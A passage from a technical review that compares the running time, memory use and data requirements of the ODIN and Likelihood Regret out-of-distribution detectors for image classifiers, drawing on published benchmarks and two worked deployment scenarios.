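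*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger slowdown. The test fed images one at a time to a LeNet on a computer with an Intel i7-9850H laptop processor. The LeNet took 0.7 milliseconds to classify an image, and ODIN's check took another 24.6 milliseconds. The check took 35 times as long as the classification, although it needs only about three or four times the arithmetic.

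The likely reason is that a LeNet is tiny, with about 100,000 weights. Preparing a backward pass, copying the image and starting each operation take some time however small the network is. In a large network, this overhead is small compared with the arithmetic, but here it probably accounts for most of the 25 milliseconds. Ferreira and colleagues don't break the time down, so inefficient code could also be part of the cause. ODIN was still the fastest of their three detectors, as the other two took 53 and 222 milliseconds.

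### Timings of Likelihood Regret

Xiao and colleagues report that Likelihood Regret takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on average, but they don't name the hardware. They call the overhead acceptable because one importance-weighted estimate of the likelihood also takes about 0.3 seconds. Likelihood Regret includes two such estimates, which would take about 0.6 seconds, so the reported time probably covers only the refit. If so, the whole score would take about 0.9 seconds on their machine.

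*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (Cai and Li, 2022) reports running times for both variants on an Nvidia GTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU. The code was based on that of Xiao and colleagues. The table shows the times in seconds per image.

| Score | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | CelebA, 128 × 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.0042 | 0.0101 |
| Encoder variant | 0.378 | 3.58 |
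| Latent variant | 0.744 | 1.56 |

On CIFAR-10, the encoder variant takes 90 times as long as plain likelihood and about half as long as the latent variant. That is 2.6 images per second, although the paper's text gives 1.3, which is the latent variant's speed. On the larger CelebA images, the latent variant is faster, and Cai and Li do not explain why. The encoder variant has to run and update the encoder at every step, so a larger encoder for larger images would slow it down more than the latent variant.

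Floto and colleagues used a faster GPU, an RTX 3090, and measured the following speeds on Fashion-MNIST:

| Score | Images per second |
|---|---|
| Their own score, one code per image | 32,200 |
| Their own score, 200 codes per image | 161 |
| Input complexity (PNG) | 102 |
| Likelihood ratio with a background model | 42.6 |
| Likelihood Regret | 2.51 |

Likelihood Regret again takes about 0.4 seconds per image, but it is unclear whether this is the time to refit the whole model or only the encoder. Floto and colleagues write that they refitted all the model's parameters, which would include the decoder's. But refitting the decoder ruins detection, and they report an AUROC of 0.912 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so their code may have refitted only the encoder.

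The input complexity score requires one importance-weighted estimate and takes about 10 milliseconds, so the two estimates in Likelihood Regret should take about 20 milliseconds, or 5% of its running time. They account for roughly half of the method's arithmetic but take less time than the refit because the GPU can process all 200 codes of an estimate together, while the refit consists of 100 small steps in sequence.

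These small steps use the GPU inefficiently. In Cai and Li's timings, each step of the encoder variant took almost 4 milliseconds. If their VAE has the layer sizes used in the count above, a step needs about 0.5 billion multiply-adds, which their GPU could finish in less than 0.1 milliseconds at its maximum speed. The GPU is therefore idle most of the time, until the next small operation starts. A faster GPU does little to reduce this idle time, which may be why the RTX 3090 was no quicker.

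Havtorn and colleagues object that refitting can require a lot of computation for the large hierarchical VAEs used to model complex images, and that it scales poorly because every image needs its own optimization. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) also criticizes the computation needed to optimize a network with millions of weights for each image. The CelebA timings support these objections, since even moderately larger images raised the encoder variant's time to more than 3 seconds.

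The additional time does not always improve detection. Cai and Li tested a VAE trained on CelebA faces, with four sets of other photographs as the foreign images. The average AUROC was 0.952 for plain likelihood, 0.877 for the encoder variant and 0.588 for the latent variant. Their method trains the VAE on images with an added channel that emphasizes outlines, and corrects the likelihood for how well the image compresses. It reached 0.984 in 0.024 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, the encoder variant had a higher average than their method, 0.926 against 0.906, but took 64 times as long.

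### Memory

ODIN needs more memory than classification alone because it has to keep each layer's output for the backward pass. A network that only classifies can discard each output once the next layer has used it. Ravikumar and colleagues estimated memory needs with a tool that analyzes a network's layers, and also measured actual GPU memory use. They report a significant overhead for most detectors by both measures, and attribute ODIN's to its backward pass.

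The memory overhead can still be small in absolute terms. Ferreira and colleagues list 2 megabytes for the LeNet and another 1.5 megabytes for ODIN. Likelihood Regret has to store the VAE's layer outputs, and the encoder variant also needs the 24 megabytes for its working copy and optimizer. A GPU processing one image at a time can easily hold this much, but a small embedded chip might not.

### Data, training and access

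Labelling the training images for ODIN's classifier can take a long time. If a person needs two seconds per image, labelling a training set the size of CIFAR-10's takes about 28 hours. The classifier must also be trained, and Liang and colleagues trained their DenseNets for 300 epochs and their Wide ResNets for 200. If the classifier already exists for another purpose, ODIN doesn't add this labelling and training.

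The main computation Likelihood Regret requires before use is training the VAE. Training the small CIFAR-10 model for 200 epochs takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds. Scoring 52,000 images with the encoder variant takes as many, so in a large deployment scoring accounts for most of the computation.

Tuning ODIN takes little computing time. Trying all 210 of the original settings on 1,000 OOD and 1,000 familiar images would take about 22 minutes at 3.1 milliseconds per image. It is harder to find OOD images that resemble those the detector will receive in use. Neither the tuning rule by Hsu and colleagues nor Likelihood Regret needs OOD images.

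Both methods still need familiar images to set the threshold, preferably ones not used in training. Ferreira and colleagues set ODIN's threshold from its scores on the training images. In their test with German traffic signs as the familiar images and Belgian signs as the unfamiliar ones, ODIN wrongly flagged 99% of the German signs as unfamiliar.

Limited access to the model can also rule out a method. ODIN's perturbation requires gradients, which are not available from online services that return only predictions, or from software that can only run a finished network forwards, as on some phones and cameras. Temperature scaling is still possible if the service or software returns precise probabilities for all classes, because their logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant, which cancels in the softmax. Likelihood Regret always needs gradients, but its users normally train the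 VAE themselves and so have them.

Some detectors require more computation during training so that they need less during use. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues train a classifier with an extra class for artificial out-of-distribution images, so detection needs only one forward pass. An epoch of this training on Tiny ImageNet took 10 minutes 23 seconds on an Nvidia V100 GPU, compared with 5 minutes 30 seconds for ordinary training.

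### A camera and an overnight check

If a camera sends 30 frames a second to a trained classifier, and a detector has to check each frame before the next one arrives, each frame must be processed within 33 milliseconds. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues measured 3.1 milliseconds for ODIN, which is well within this limit. On the laptop processor with a LeNet, classification and detection together took 25.4 milliseconds, which is also fast enough. But these timings are for small images and networks. With a classifier that takes 15 milliseconds per forward pass, ODIN would need at least 45 milliseconds per frame and would fall behind.

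Likelihood Regret is too slow for this camera. The encoder variant takes 0.378 seconds per image, so it could check only one frame in 12. The latent variant might keep up with the frame rate if images were processed in batches, but on the same GPU each result would arrive at least 0.7 seconds late, after more than 20 further frames. If there is no classifier, a VAE score without refitting is a better choice. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (Feng, 2021) reports times of less than 10 milliseconds for each of three such detectors on a workstation with an Intel Xeon processor.

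At this rate, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar frames produces 1.5 false alarms per second, so the system needs another rule, such as reacting only when it flags several frames in a row.

Suppose someone has to check 100,000 new images overnight and has a clean collection of familiar images, but no labels. ODIN can't be used because there is no classifier. If the images are 32 by 32 pixels and the VAE is already trained, the encoder variant of Likelihood Regret would take 10.5 hours on one GTX 2080 Ti, or a little over 5 hours on two, since each image can be scored separately. At 128 by 128 pixels, it would take more than four days on one GPU.

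The latent variant would take almost 21 hours at its published speed for small images, but batching could shorten this considerably. It may also be less accurate than the encoder variant. Xiao and colleagues found only a small difference between the two, but in Cai and Li's CIFAR-10 tests, the average AUROC was 0.696 for the latent variant and 0.926 for the encoder variant. It would be sensible to compare both on a small sample before the overnight run.

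If a suitable classifier already exists, ODIN needs no more labels and could score all 100,000 images in about five minutes. Likelihood Regret would then no longer have an advantage in computing time, and would be worth using only if it were more accurate on the kind of foreign image expected, as it is for digits among pictures of clothing.
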